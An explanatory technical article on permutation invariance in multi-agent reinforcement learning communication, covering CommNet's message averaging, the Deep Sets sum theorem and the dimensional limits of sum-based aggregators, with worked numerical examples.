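# Permutation invariance in multi-agent communication: why the order of incoming messages should not change an agent's output

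## What it means for message order not to matter

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is a program that controls one body or makes one stream of decisions. It might control a warehouse robot, a car at a junction, or a unit in a strategy game. In the cooperative version, all agents work for a common reward. At each time step, every agent receives an observation and picks an action. Each agent sees only part of the environment, and a good decision often depends on something only a teammate can see.

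The usual remedy is to let agents send each other messages. Each agent's neural network chooses an action and also computes a vector of numbers that summarises what the agent has observed, and the agent sends this vector to its teammates. The meaning of these numbers is learned in training, because messages that lead to better actions lead to more reward. Most of these teams also use parameter sharing, meaning that all agents run the same network with the same weights. *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Morris, Barrett and Pretorius, 2022) uses parameter sharing by default because it often makes training faster and more stable.

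An agent with five teammates may therefore hold five vectors at once, and its network has to take them in some order. That order is usually arbitrary. In a simulator, it follows the index numbers that a programmer gave the agents. On a radio channel, senders compete for access and delays vary, so messages from a single step can arrive in any order, as *Learning Practical Communication Strategies in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2022) points out. In the paper's example, an agent hears from teammates 2, 3 and 4, and it should produce the same encoding whether the messages arrive as (2, 3, 4) or (3, 4, 2). A function is permutation invariant if its output is the same for every ordering of its inputs.

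### Lists, sets and multisets

The messages an agent receives can be modeled as a multiset, a collection without order in which the same item can occur more than once. The lists (2, 5, 1) and (5, 1, 2) are different, but as multisets they are the same. A set also ignores order, but it ignores repetition too, so {5, 5, 1} and {5, 1} are the same set. Repetition can matter in communication because two teammates may send identical vectors, and the receiver may need to register that they agree. Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly model the messages that reach an agent as a multiset whose size changes from step to step.

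Computers store everything as lists, however, so the network has to treat a list as though it had no order. The most direct way of feeding messages to a network fails to do this. Suppose three teammates send one number each: 2, 5 and 1. The receiver concatenates them, that is, joins them end to end, and a layer with weights 1, 2 and 3 multiplies and adds:

2×1 + 5×2 + 1×3 = 15

If the same three messages arrive in the order 5, 1, 2, the layer gives 5×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 = 13. The six possible orders produce six different outputs, from 12 to 20, because each weight belongs to a position in the list. With one shared weight of 2 for all positions, every order gives 16.

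*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication (2022)* describes concatenation as introducing no preference among messages. This is true of the concatenation itself, but the next layer introduces a preference by applying different weights to the first message than to the second.

With the shared weight, messages of 4, 3 and 1 also give 16, so the receiver can no longer distinguish them from 2, 5 and 1. Concatenation avoids this problem because it is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. An aggregator, the function that turns all received messages into one fixed-size vector, should ideally be both invariant and injective. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur et al., 2017) proves a theorem on sums that shows how far this is possible. An invariant receiver can still give an urgent message ten times the weight of a routine one, provided that the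 extra weight depends on the message's content and not on its position in the list.

### Invariant receivers, equivariant teams

Write x for a list of inputs (x₁, …, xₙ) and σ·x for the same list after a shuffle σ. Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define two properties in this notation. A function f is permutation invariant if, for every shuffle σ,

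f(σ·x) = f(x)

and it is permutation equivariant if, for every shuffle σ,

f(σ·x) = σ·f(x).

An equivariant function returns one output for each item in its input list. Reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way without changing their values. Adding three numbers is invariant, while doubling each of them is equivariant, since doubling turns (2, 5, 1) into (4, 10, 2) and (5, 1, 2) into (10, 2, 4).

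An agent combines many incoming messages into one summary, and that summary should be invariant to the order of the messages. The team as a whole maps n observations to n actions, and this map should instead be equivariant, meaning that reordering the observations reorders the actions in the same way. Suppose the first robot faces a fire and the second faces a locked door, so the correct actions are (extinguish, unlock). If the robots trade places, an equivariant map returns (unlock, extinguish), but an invariant map still returns (extinguish, unlock), which gives both robots the wrong action.

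A team is equivariant if its members are invariant receivers with shared weights. Suppose every agent runs the same network on its own observation and an invariant summary of its teammates' messages. Reordering the team leaves each agent with the same observation and the same multiset of messages, so it computes the same action at a new place in the list. Xu and colleagues also show the converse, that in any equivariant team map an agent's output depends on its own input and the unordered collection of everyone's inputs. One drawback is that agents with identical inputs get identical outputs, which is a problem when two drones see the same empty field and should fly apart.

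Zaheer and colleagues worked out what equivariance demands of a single neural layer. Let each of n agents contribute one number, and let the layer return one number per agent. An ordinary layer has n×n weights, one for each pair of input and output. It is equivariant if and only if all the weights from an agent to itself are equal and all the weights between different agents are equal. Two free numbers remain, λ and γ, and before the usual nonlinear step each agent's output is

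λ × (its own number) + γ × (the total over the team).

With λ = 3 and γ = 1, the inputs (2, 5, 1) sum to 8 and give (14, 23, 11). Reordering the inputs to (5, 1, 2) gives (23, 11, 14), the same values in the new order. For a team of ten, this leaves two weights instead of 100.

### Why build the property in

A network that concatenates its messages could learn from data that their order is irrelevant, but the number of possible orderings grows quickly, from 120 for five messages to 3,628,800 for ten. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) observe in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that an ordinary network that gives the right answer for one ordering may not give it for another, and that in the worst case it would have to learn each ordering separately. Real networks carry over some of what they learn from one ordering to the next, so the number of orderings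 is an upper limit on what a network must learn and a poor estimate of the typical amount.

Concatenating messages also makes the number of weights grow with the number of messages. Ten messages of 64 numbers each make an input of 640 numbers, and a layer of 128 units needs 640 × 128 = 81,920 weights to process it. A layer that applies the same weights to every message needs 64 × 128 = 8,192, and it still needs only 8,192 with twenty messages, when the concatenating layer needs twice as many as before. Each shared weight is also trained on all ten messages at every step, while a weight in the concatenating layer is trained only on the message in its own slot. If some messages fail to arrive, the shared layer can run unchanged, but the concatenating layer needs filler in the empty slots.

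*Advances in Set Function Learning* (Xie and Tong, 2025) describes two ways to get permutation invariance besides sharing weights and then summing, averaging or taking the maximum. The first is to sort the inputs into a standard order before they enter the network. In the example above, the messages always become 1, 2, 5, and the weights 1, 2 and 3 always give 20. Sorting is exact, but real messages are vectors, and under a rule such as "sort by the first entry", a tiny change in one entry can make two messages swap positions and get quite different weights. The second is to train on shuffled copies of each example. The network can still use order if it turns out to matter, but it is only approximately invariant, and ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to train on them all.

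Machine-learning researchers call a built-in assumption of this kind an inductive bias, which Battaglia and colleagues define as something that lets a learning algorithm favour one solution over another independently of the observed data. Hu and Krishnamachari argue that permutation invariance shrinks the space of functions that training has to search and rules out accidental correlations with index numbers. For instance, a network that concatenates messages might come to rely on slot 3 only because the agent in that slot often stood near the goal early in training. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2025)* counts explicit invariance or equivariance among the main design principles for policies that have to work with changing teammates.

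The argument for permutation invariance is plausible when teammates are interchangeable and their messages belong to the same moment. But Battaglia and colleagues warn that an inductive bias that does not match the problem can hurt by constraining the solution too much, and it takes training runs, such as those in *PIC (2019)*, to find out whether this one helps.

### Shuffling the list and renaming the agents

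Shuffling the listing order means giving a receiver the same messages in a different sequence. Relabelling means exchanging the names or index numbers of the agents themselves. The two are easy to confuse because index numbers often determine the order in which messages are listed.

Sender IDs pull them apart. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 send the values 2, 5 and 1 to agent 4, and each attaches its own number to its message. Agent 4 multiplies every value by its sender's number and adds the results:

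1×2 + 2×5 + 3×1 = 15

The receiving agent can read the messages in any order and still get 15, because each message includes its own multiplier. Its use of the messages therefore fully meets the definition of permutation invariance. But if the senders are renamed so that the agent with the value 5 becomes agent 1, the agent with the value 1 becomes agent 2, and the agent with the value 2 becomes agent 3, the result is 1×5 + 2×1 + 3×2 = 13, even though nothing else has changed. The concatenation example gave the same two results, 15 and 13. A fixed slot in a concatenated list works as a sender ID, and putting an ID inside the message leads to the same unequal treatment of senders, even though the listing order no longer matters.

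Whether that is a defect depends on the team. If one robot has the only gripper, its teammates should know which messages come from it. IDs also let two agents with the same view act differently. But Morris and colleagues note that a network with unique IDs has to learn to handle all n! ways of assigning them, which may take many training steps. Invariance removes the need to learn all n! message orders, but IDs bring back the same number of cases.

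Recent systems treat message reordering and agent relabelling as separate design problems. In Hu and Krishnamachari's system, the output of each agent's message encoder does not depend on the order in which messages are listed. A different network merges the agents' individual value estimates into one team value during training. Its output does not change when agents are relabelled, provided that each agent's data moves with its name. QMIX, a widely used earlier method, does not guarantee invariance to relabelling, because it generates its merging weights as one long vector with a fixed agent order.

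Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MAWAM*, distinguish two kinds of reordering for robot teams. Their model generates actions and predicted camera views for teams of two to four robot arms in simulation, and each robot has an identity code. In stream reordering, a robot's code, cameras, state, actions and task role all move together to another place in the input, and the outputs should move with them. This holds only approximately, because one component that distinguishes camera views stays tied to the input position. In vertex reassignment, the robots keep their places and only their identity codes change. The researchers randomise both during training so that the model doesn't associate any code or position with a particular job.

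They separate a robot's role, such as holding the camera, from its identity, and the role does matter. When they swapped only the role labels at test time, the success rate fell from 78% to zero on one task and from 100% to zero on another. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which was still based on the original division of labour.

### When order is information

Morris and colleagues limit their claim to messages that an agent receives at the same time step, and this restriction is important. If a scout reports "the bridge is clear" at step 3 and "the bridge is blocked" at step 4, a receiver that pools both reports without keeping their order cannot tell whether to cross.

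Agents commonly use memory to preserve the order of messages across steps. In Hu and Krishnamachari's system, each agent has a recurrent network that updates an internal state once per step. The agent pools the messages from one step without regard to order, then uses the result to update its state before the next step's messages arrive. The state can therefore reflect the order of the steps but not the order of messages within a step.

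This works as long as messages arrive on time. *CoDe* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies channels whose delays exceed the interval between decisions and vary from message to message, so that reports from different moments reach an agent together. Each message contains the sender's number, a vector for the sender's intent (what it is likely to do over the next few steps), a vector of content, and the sending time. The receiver keeps the latest message from every teammate and weights each by how well the sender's intent matches its own. It then multiplies that weight by a discount factor raised to the message's age in steps. With a factor of 0.9, a fresh message keeps its full weight and a message five steps old keeps 59% of it. The receiver adds up the weighted messages, so older messages count for less but their order in the buffer doesn't affect the sum.

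A reply needs a pointer to the message it answers as well as a time stamp. If one agent has asked two questions, a teammate's "yes" at step 6 is useless until the receiver knows which question it answers. Battaglia and colleagues mention both devices in a footnote, saying that one can put an index into the items themselves or encode a chain or partial ordering in the links between them.

The receiver must also combine each message's stamp with its content before adding anything up. If it codes "clear" as +1 and "blocked" as −1 and totals the contents and stamps separately, it gets 0 and 7 for both "clear at 3, blocked at 4" and "blocked at 3, clear at 4". If it instead multiplies each content by its stamp before adding, it gets 3 − 4 = −1 for the first pair and −3 + 4 = +1 for the second. Neither result depends on the order in which the messages are listed, but only multiplying first lets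 the agent tell whether it can cross the bridge.

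## CommNet: agents that average each other's messages

CommNet (Communication Neural Net) was one of the first systems in which agents learned what to send each other. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, treat a cooperative team as a single large network that maps all the agents' observations to their actions. They also note that the order of the agents does not matter.

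All agents share the same weights and receive the same reward. Their messages are vectors of continuous numbers, so if a car brakes too late, the training procedure can trace the error back through the messages the car received and adjust the weights that produced them. It can't do this with discrete symbols, so the senders would have to find useful symbols by trial and error.

### One forward pass

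An encoder r first turns agent j's observation sⱼ into a vector, hⱼ⁰ = r(sⱼ), which serves as the agent's hidden state. The hidden state then passes through K communication steps. At each step, a module f computes a new hidden state from the old one and a communication vector c:

hⱼⁱ⁺¹ = fⁱ(hⱼⁱ, cⱼⁱ)

The next communication vector is the mean of the other agents' new hidden states, where J is the number of agents:

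cⱼⁱ⁺¹ = (sum of hₖⁱ⁺¹ over all agents k ≠ j) / (J − 1)

The vector c⁰ is zero in most of the experiments, so the first update uses only the agent's own observation. Later updates also use teammates' states. After the last step, a decoder turns the hidden state into a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities.

Each CommNet agent broadcasts its hidden state, so there is no separate message format. Averaging these states takes little computation. Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, add up all the hidden states once, then subtract each agent's own state from the total and divide.

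Suppose three agents have single-number hidden states of 2, 5 and 1. The first agent receives the mean of 5 and 1, which is 3. The second receives 1.5 and the third 3.5. If f multiplies an agent's own state by 3 and the incoming mean by 2, then adds the results, the new states are 12, 18 and 10. In the next exchange, the first agent receives the mean of 18 and 10, which both depend on the messages sent in the first exchange. An agent, such as a car, can therefore respond to how a second agent reacted to a third.

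A second round of messages can be worth the extra bandwidth. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026) trained CommNet on a small simulated road junction with five cars. Its success rate was 0.74 with one round of messages per move and substantially higher with two.

### One block on the diagonal, another everywhere else

Now let f be a single neural layer. It multiplies the agent's own state by a weight matrix H and the incoming mean by a weight matrix C, adds the two, and applies a nonlinear function. If the hidden states of three agents are stacked into one long vector, the linear part of the whole team's update is a multiplication by one large matrix T:

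```
H     C/2   C/2
C/2   H     C/2
C/2   C/2   H
```

Each row of T belongs to a receiver and each column to a sender. H connects each agent to itself, and C/2 connects each pair of different agents, where 2 is J − 1. In the numerical example, T has 3 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues call T permutation invariant. This is true of the matrix, because exchanging two agents swaps two rows and the same two columns, which leaves T unchanged. But the function that T computes is equivariant, meaning that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. If the hidden states are (5, 1, 2) instead of (2, 5, 1), the new states are (18, 10, 12) instead of (12, 18, 10).

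This is the weight pattern that Zaheer and colleagues showed to be necessary for an equivariant layer, and they cite CommNet as a special case. Their version sums over the whole team, while CommNet leaves out the receiver's own state, but each form is easy to convert into the other. For example, three times an agent's own number plus the sum of the others' numbers equals twice its own number plus the sum of everyone's. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) writes the general layer as CommNet does, with one linear map for the item itself and another for the sum of the rest.

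Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2016), in *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds*, published the same theorem about six months after CommNet appeared. They also show why stacking such layers is safe. If f and g are both equivariant, then

g(f(σ·x)) = g(σ·f(x)) = σ·g(f(x)),

so applying one after the other is equivariant too. CommNet's encoder and decoder handle each agent separately with shared weights, so they are also equivariant, and the property holds all the way from observations to action probabilities. It doesn't depend on f being a single layer, because all agents share f and the mean is an invariant summary.

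With ten agents and 50 numbers per hidden state, the two blocks contain 5,000 weights, while an unrestricted T would have 250,000.

### Agents that join and leave

Every agent uses the same two blocks, so T can grow or shrink with the team. Dividing by J − 1 keeps the incoming numbers in a range the module was trained on. If a typical hidden value is 0.5, four teammates add up to 2 and nineteen add up to 9.5, but the mean is 0.5 in both cases. However, the receiver can't tell from the mean how many teammates contributed. JangoAI's *Communication Neural Network (CommNet)*, a copy of the training code on GitHub, averages by default and offers summing as an option.

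Reviewers for NIPS, which accepted *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016), raised two questions about changing teams. One reviewer asked whether randomly initialised newcomers could train alongside the existing agents. Because the agents share weights, a newcomer of the same kind can run a copy of the trained network. The other question, about communicating in lockstep, is harder to answer. Every agent needs the others' hidden states before it can compute its next one, so one slow sender delays the whole team.

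Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried a version with local connectivity, in which an agent averages only the hidden states of teammates within a certain range. In T, the blocks for out-of-range pairs become zero, and the average in each row is taken over that agent's number of neighbours. The network stays equivariant if each agent keeps the same neighbours when the list is reordered, which is automatic when the agents' locations determine their neighbours. On a hard road layout with four connected junctions and up to 20 cars, the local version failed in 21.1% of games and the broadcast version in 22.5%. The standard deviations were 3.4 and 6.1 points, so the two are about equal, but the local version needs fewer messages.

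A network that can run with any team size may still perform badly at some sizes. *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams* (2019) reports on a different model with shared weights, trained with five agents and then run with two to eight. With unrestricted communication, its success rate on a coverage task was 98% with five agents, 83% with six and 41% with eight. On a formation task, the rate was 100% with five agents and 1% with two or eight. CommNet's tests included teams whose size changed as cars came and went, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues reported no test on teams larger than those in training.

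### The lever game

A simple game shows that agents can take different actions even when the network ignores their order. In each round, the game draws five agents at random from a pool of 500. Each agent observes only its own ID number and must pull one of five levers without seeing what the others do. The team's reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled.

One solution is for every agent to count the received IDs that are smaller than its own. Suppose agent 212 hears from agents 47, 390, 8 and 455. Two of these IDs are smaller, so it pulls the third lever. Agent 8 counts zero and pulls the first, agent 455 counts four and pulls the fifth, and all five agents pull different levers. The count does not depend on the order in which an agent reads the messages.

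Agents can do this even if they receive only an average. Suppose each message has 500 slots, and slot k contains 1 if the sender's ID is below k and 0 otherwise. If two of the four senders have IDs below 212, slot 212 of the average is 2/4 = 0.5, and multiplying by 4 recovers the count. CommNet's hidden states in this game had only 128 numbers, so training had to find a more compact code. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a trained model, the points were arranged smoothly in order of ID, which suggests that the agents communicate their IDs.

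In supervised training, each agent learned from the correct lever, which was found by sorting the IDs. In reinforcement learning, the agents received only the reward. On average, CommNet pulled 99% of the five levers after supervised training and 94% after reinforcement learning. The same network without communication pulled 59% in both cases.

Comparing CommNet with the silent agents' score of 0.59 somewhat overstates the benefit of communication. Five agents pulling levers at random leave any given lever untouched with probability (4/5)⁵ = 0.33, so on average they cover 0.67 of the levers. The trained silent agents did worse than random, so 0.67 is a fairer baseline for CommNet's scores.

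Without the IDs, all five agents would have identical inputs and therefore identical action probabilities, which would limit the team's average score to 0.67. The BiCNet paper later criticised CommNet for this symmetry. A common fix is to add IDs or random noise to the inputs.

### Stories with an order

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also had to add order information for bAbI, a set of 20 toy question-answering tasks. They gave each sentence of a short story its own agent and broadcast the question to all the agents as the first communication vector. Some answers depend on the sequence of events, so they added to each sentence a special word encoding that sentence's distance from the end of the story. The network then adds up all the hidden states and picks an answer word.

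CommNet's mean error was 7.1%, against 15.2% without communication. MemN2N, a network designed for reasoning over such stories, had an error of 4.2%.

### The traffic junction

The main test of cooperation is a road junction on a 14 × 14 grid. Cars enter from four directions, with at most ten on the grid at once, and each follows one of three routes. At every step a car either moves forward or brakes. It sees only the 3 × 3 area around itself but can send messages to all other cars. The team loses 10 points for each collision and a small amount for every step a car spends on the road. A game lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if any cars collide.

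Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared CommNet with a model in which cars do not communicate, a model in which they send discrete symbols, and a fully connected network. The fully connected network concatenates all the hidden states and places no restriction on T, so it works only for a fixed number of agents in a fixed order. They built each model with three types of module: a plain feedforward network (MLP), a recurrent network (RNN), and an LSTM, a recurrent network with better control over what it stores. The table gives the failure rates in percent, averaged over five training runs.

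| Model | MLP | RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 20.6 | 19.5 | 9.4 |
| Discrete symbols | 15.8 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| Fully connected | 12.5 | 34.8 | 4.8 |
| CommNet | 2.2 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

CommNet had the lowest failure rate with every module. With the RNN, the fully connected network did worse than cars that couldn't communicate, though its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points. When the cars had no vision, CommNet still succeeded in 90% of games.

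Most of the vectors the cars sent were close to zero. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that this is because the cars share one channel, and none could be understood if they all talked at once. But the sum of the messages is still divided by J − 1, so if one of nine other cars sends a warning and the rest send almost nothing, the warning arrives at a ninth of its original strength.

These failure rates also depend on how the researchers trained the network. On an easier 7 × 7 junction with up to five cars, the original CommNet failed in 0.3% of games. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.74 on a junction with the same grid size, number of cars and final arrival rate. Sukhbaatar and colleagues increased the traffic gradually during training, which may explain part of the gap.

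### What the fully connected baseline leaves open

The fully connected network can represent anything that CommNet's layers can, since its weights could match CommNet's block pattern. Its higher failure rates must therefore come from training, but the comparison doesn't show which feature of CommNet made training easier. Besides having a fixed agent order, the baseline has about 50 times as many weights in each communication layer and learns separately how to drive the car in each slot.

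A NIPS reviewer suspected that the baseline had too many parameters, since a controller that sees everything ought to do at least as well as cars with partial views. The reviewer also asked for a comparison with a dense network with shared weights, which the published paper does not include. Results from a combat game in the same paper also suggest a training problem. With RNN modules, the fully connected team won 2.9% of its battles, compared with 37.3% for agents without communication and 44.4% for CommNet.

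A comparison by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of order, though it involves no agents. They trained networks with similar numbers of layers and parameters to predict the sum of several handwritten digits from images. With three images per set, a network that concatenated the images eventually did well, because the 10,000 training sets covered most of the orderings. With six images, the concatenating network memorised its training examples, while the permutation-invariant network reached over 80% accuracy. This supports the idea that order-sensitivity itself hurts performance, and that it hurts more as the number of inputs grows.

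### Where a plain average works, and where it fails

Averaging messages can work better than attention, which weights each message according to its content. Vanneste and colleagues compared the two on a counting task. Each agent receives one of two labels drawn from a larger pool and must say how many other agents have the same label. With three agents and 24 possible labels, teams using CommNet's average got 0.993 of the maximum reward, and teams using attention got 0.847. With 16 agents and three possible labels, the scores were 0.564 and 0.492.

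Averaging worked because the agents learned messages that the receiver could usually recover from the mean. In a smaller version with eight labels, they placed the labels along a curve, using one number that grew roughly exponentially and another that grew roughly logarithmically. If the labels were evenly spaced on a straight line, the mean of labels 2 and 4 would be the same as the mean of two 3s. On the curve, only two combinations had almost the same midpoint, so the receiver can nearly always work out which two messages were averaged. The task favours averaging, though, because every message matters equally in a count and attention has extra weights to train.

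In driving, a car in the next lane can matter much more than one far behind. In *IntNet*, Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026) used CommNet as a baseline in simulated traffic and measured how often all the self-driving cars reached their destinations. Compared with no communication, CommNet raised this rate from 62.6% to 64.1% on a highway and from 10.3% to 26.3% in lane merging, but lowered it from 65.3% to 41.0% at an intersection. MAGIC, a system that chooses which agents communicate and weights their messages by content, reached 75.4% at the same intersection.

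## Sum encoders: the Deep Sets theorem and a team on a radio channel

CommNet averages incoming messages, so the receiver can't tell how many teammates sent one. A sum keeps more information if the receiver first passes each message through an encoder, a function that turns it into a number or a vector. Zaheer and colleagues proved that, for a large class of messages, every permutation-invariant receiver can compute its output from a sum of encoded messages.

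### The theorem

Their theorem concerns functions of a set X whose elements come from a countable universe. A universe is countable if one can number its possible elements 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. The whole numbers are countable, and so are all the messages that fit into 100 bytes. The real numbers between 0 and 1 are not. Over a countable universe, a function f ignores order if and only if it has the form

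f(X) = ρ(sum of φ(x) over all x in X)

Here φ is the encoder, which processes each element separately, and ρ is an outer function that maps the sum to the output. Zaheer and colleagues replace both with neural networks and call the resulting architecture DeepSets. The encoder can also take other inputs, such as the receiver's state, so that different receivers encode the same message differently.

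One direction of the theorem is easy. Addition doesn't depend on order, so any function of this form is permutation invariant.

The other direction is less obvious, because φ processes each message alone. A car may need to brake only if the car ahead has stopped and the car behind is far away, so it can't decide to brake from either message alone. The proof handles this by choosing φ so that different collections of messages always have different totals. The outer function can then recover the full collection from the total and apply f to it.

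Suppose a rescue robot can receive four possible messages, numbered 0 to 3: "all clear", "fire", "person trapped" and "door blocked". It receives at most three at a time. Let φ encode message k as 4 to the power k, which gives the codes 1, 4, 16 and 64. If two teammates report a fire and one reports a blocked door, the multiset is {1, 1, 3} and the total is

4 + 4 + 64 = 72

To decode it, the robot writes 72 in base 4, as a sum of 64s, 16s, 4s and 1s:

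72 = 1×64 + 0×16 + 2×4 + 0×1

The digits 1, 0, 2, 0 give the message counts: one blocked door, nobody trapped, two fires and no "all clear". There are 35 multisets of at most three messages, and each has a different total between 0 and 192. The outer function can therefore implement any rule based on these counts, such as "fetch the axe if at least two teammates report a fire and a door is blocked".

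The limit of three messages matters because four reports of a fire would add up to 16, which is also the code for one trapped person. If an agent can receive up to N messages, powers of N + 1 avoid the problem.

Zaheer and colleagues proved the theorem for sets, not multisets, using a similar code with negative powers of 4. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, point out that this code fails for multisets and repair the proof with prime numbers. They assign each possible message its own prime and encode it as minus the logarithm of that prime. The sum of the codes is then minus the logarithm of the product of the primes. Because that product has only one factorisation into primes, the sum identifies the multiset. With the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 for the robot's four messages, {1, 1, 3} gives the product 3 × 3 × 7 = 63, and no other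 multiset does. This works for any finite number of copies.

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) has the version most relevant to communicating agents, which states that if the set of possible messages is countable, some encoder gives every multiset of bounded size a different sum. One such encoder turns each message into a vector that has a slot for every possible message, with a 1 in that message's slot and 0 everywhere else. The sum is then the list of counts, here (0, 2, 0, 1).

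### What a sum, a mean and a maximum keep

The table compares pairs of multisets in which each message is a single number.

| Messages | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Sum of (x, x²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} and {2, 2} | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 2 | (4, 10) and (4, 8) |
| {1, 3} and {3, 3} | 4 and 6 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 3 | (4, 10) and (6, 18) |
| {1, 3} and {1, 1, 3, 3} | 4 and 8 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | (4, 10) and (8, 20) |

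The messages {1, 3} and {2, 2} both sum to 4, and no network applied after the sum can tell them apart. The encoder therefore has to come before the addition. If φ encodes x as (x, x²), the totals are (4, 10) and (4, 8), which differ in the second entry. Hu and colleagues object on these grounds to earlier communication systems, which add or average the raw messages and only then apply a network.

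The same encoder would let the mean distinguish this pair, giving (2, 5) and (2, 4), but not {1, 3} and {1, 1, 3, 3}. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) states that no encoder makes the mean or the maximum injective. Duplicating every message doubles both the total and the number of messages, so the mean stays the same, and a second copy of a message never changes a maximum. A mean can therefore preserve the proportions of different messages but not their counts, and a maximum can at best preserve which messages occur.

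Losing the count is sometimes an advantage. If two robots see the same fire, the sum counts it twice, and the receiver has to work out that there is only one fire. A sum also grows with the size of the team, which CommNet prevents by dividing by J − 1.

Paulos, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate*, encountered a mild version of this problem. In their simulated game, defenders move along the edge of a circle and try to catch intruders before they enter. Each defender broadcasts a short message, and each receiver encodes the messages it hears and adds up the encodings. The defenders were trained in teams of up to nine to imitate an expert program that could see the whole field, then tested in teams of up to 15. They nearly matched the expert up to the trained size and gradually fell behind in larger teams.

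### Why real numbers need more room

The base-4 code is impractical for the messages that neural networks send. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of greyscale pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. There are 2^524,288 such pictures, so the code has to assign enormous exponents to some of them. Adding or removing one of those pictures would change the total by an amount far too small for any computer to store.

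The underlying problem is that neural networks with the usual activation functions are continuous, meaning that small changes in their input produce only small changes in their output. To decode the base-4 total, ρ would have to respond sharply to tiny differences.

For real numbers, Zaheer and colleagues proved their theorem only for sets of a fixed size and conjectured that it held in general. Wagstaff and colleagues showed in 2019 that it does not, at least with continuous functions. If an agent receives up to M messages, each a single real number, the sum needs at least M dimensions to represent every continuous permutation-invariant function, and M dimensions are enough.

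One dimension is too few even for two messages. Suppose two teammates each send a reading between −1 and 1, and the receiver needs the gap between the readings. For any continuous encoder that outputs one number, some reading between −1 and 1 has a code exactly halfway between the codes of −1 and 1. If both teammates send that reading, the total is the same as if one had sent −1 and the other 1, so the receiver can't tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 2.

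With φ(x) = eˣ, for instance, the codes of −1 and 1 are 0.368 and 2.718, and the code halfway between them, 1.543, is that of the reading 0.434. The codes for {−1, 1} and {0.434, 0.434} both sum to 3.086, so the receiver has to give the same answer for both pairs. The true gap is 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so the receiver's best answer is 1, which is wrong by 1 each time. It could do equally well by ignoring the messages and always answering 1.

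Wagstaff and colleagues extend this to any number of messages in the 2021 paper. Their test function sorts the messages, takes the largest, subtracts the second largest, adds the third, and so on. If the sum has fewer dimensions than there are messages, the encoder's worst error on this function is at least as large as that of a constant answer. Training longer or adding layers to φ and ρ can't bring the error below that bound.

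The 2019 proof uses a more familiar function, the maximum. Suppose that ρ can read the maximum off the sum for any number of messages, and that two multisets have the same sum:

1. Both must have the same maximum, because ρ receives the same input.
2. Subtracting the code of that maximum from both sums leaves two equal sums for the remaining messages.
3. The remaining messages must therefore have the same maximum too, and the argument repeats until no messages are left.

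The two multisets are therefore identical, so if the maximum can be computed from the sum, the sum must determine every message. But M numbers in sorted order fill an M-dimensional region, and a standard result of topology is that no continuous function can map such a region into fewer dimensions without sending two different points to the same point.

An encoder that outputs the powers x, x², up to x to the power M reaches the limit. With two messages, the receiver gets their sum and the sum of their squares. If these sums are 4 and 10, the product of the messages is (4² − 10)/2 = 3, and the only two numbers that add up to 4 and multiply to 3 are 1 and 3. If the sums are 4 and 8, the product is 4 and both messages are 2. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives the same count for graph networks, where a node needs as many aggregators as it has neighbours.

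Some functions, such as the maximum, are much easier to approximate than to represent exactly. If φ(x) = e^(ax) for some large number a, and ρ takes the logarithm of the sum and divides by a, the result exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(M)/a. For ten messages and a = 25, the error is below 0.1, even though the sum has only one dimension. The limit therefore applies to receivers that may have to compute any permutation-invariant function, and a particular task can need far fewer dimensions.

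### How much a fixed-size summary has to hold

The limit depends on the total count of numbers in the messages, and a message usually contains many. Ten messages of 64 numbers each have 640 numbers in total, so no continuous encoder can compress them into a summary of 128 numbers without sometimes giving different sets of messages the same summary. A designer fixes the summary's size before training, but the number of messages may change during use.

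In 2019, Wagstaff and colleagues tested how this affects training. They trained a sum network to predict the median of a list of numbers, varying the length of the list and the number of dimensions in the sum. For each list length, adding dimensions reduced the error up to a point, after which it made no difference. That point rose roughly in proportion to the length of the list but always stayed below the theoretical limit. The researchers attribute this to the networks learning to estimate the median for the kinds of list they saw in training, which takes less information than computing it exactly for every possible list.

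The size of the summary can also be chosen separately from the size of the messages. In the perimeter game of Paulos and colleagues, defenders who could see in all directions nearly matched the expert when each message was a single 8-bit number, which has only 256 possible values. Before adding the messages, the receiver expands each one into a vector of 2,048 numbers, more than enough for a separate counter for every possible message. One byte was enough because all defenders saw the same intruders, so the only new information in a message was the sender's position on the circle. When each defender could see only a 180-degree field, some intruders were visible to only one defender or to none, but two bytes were still enough to get close to the expert.

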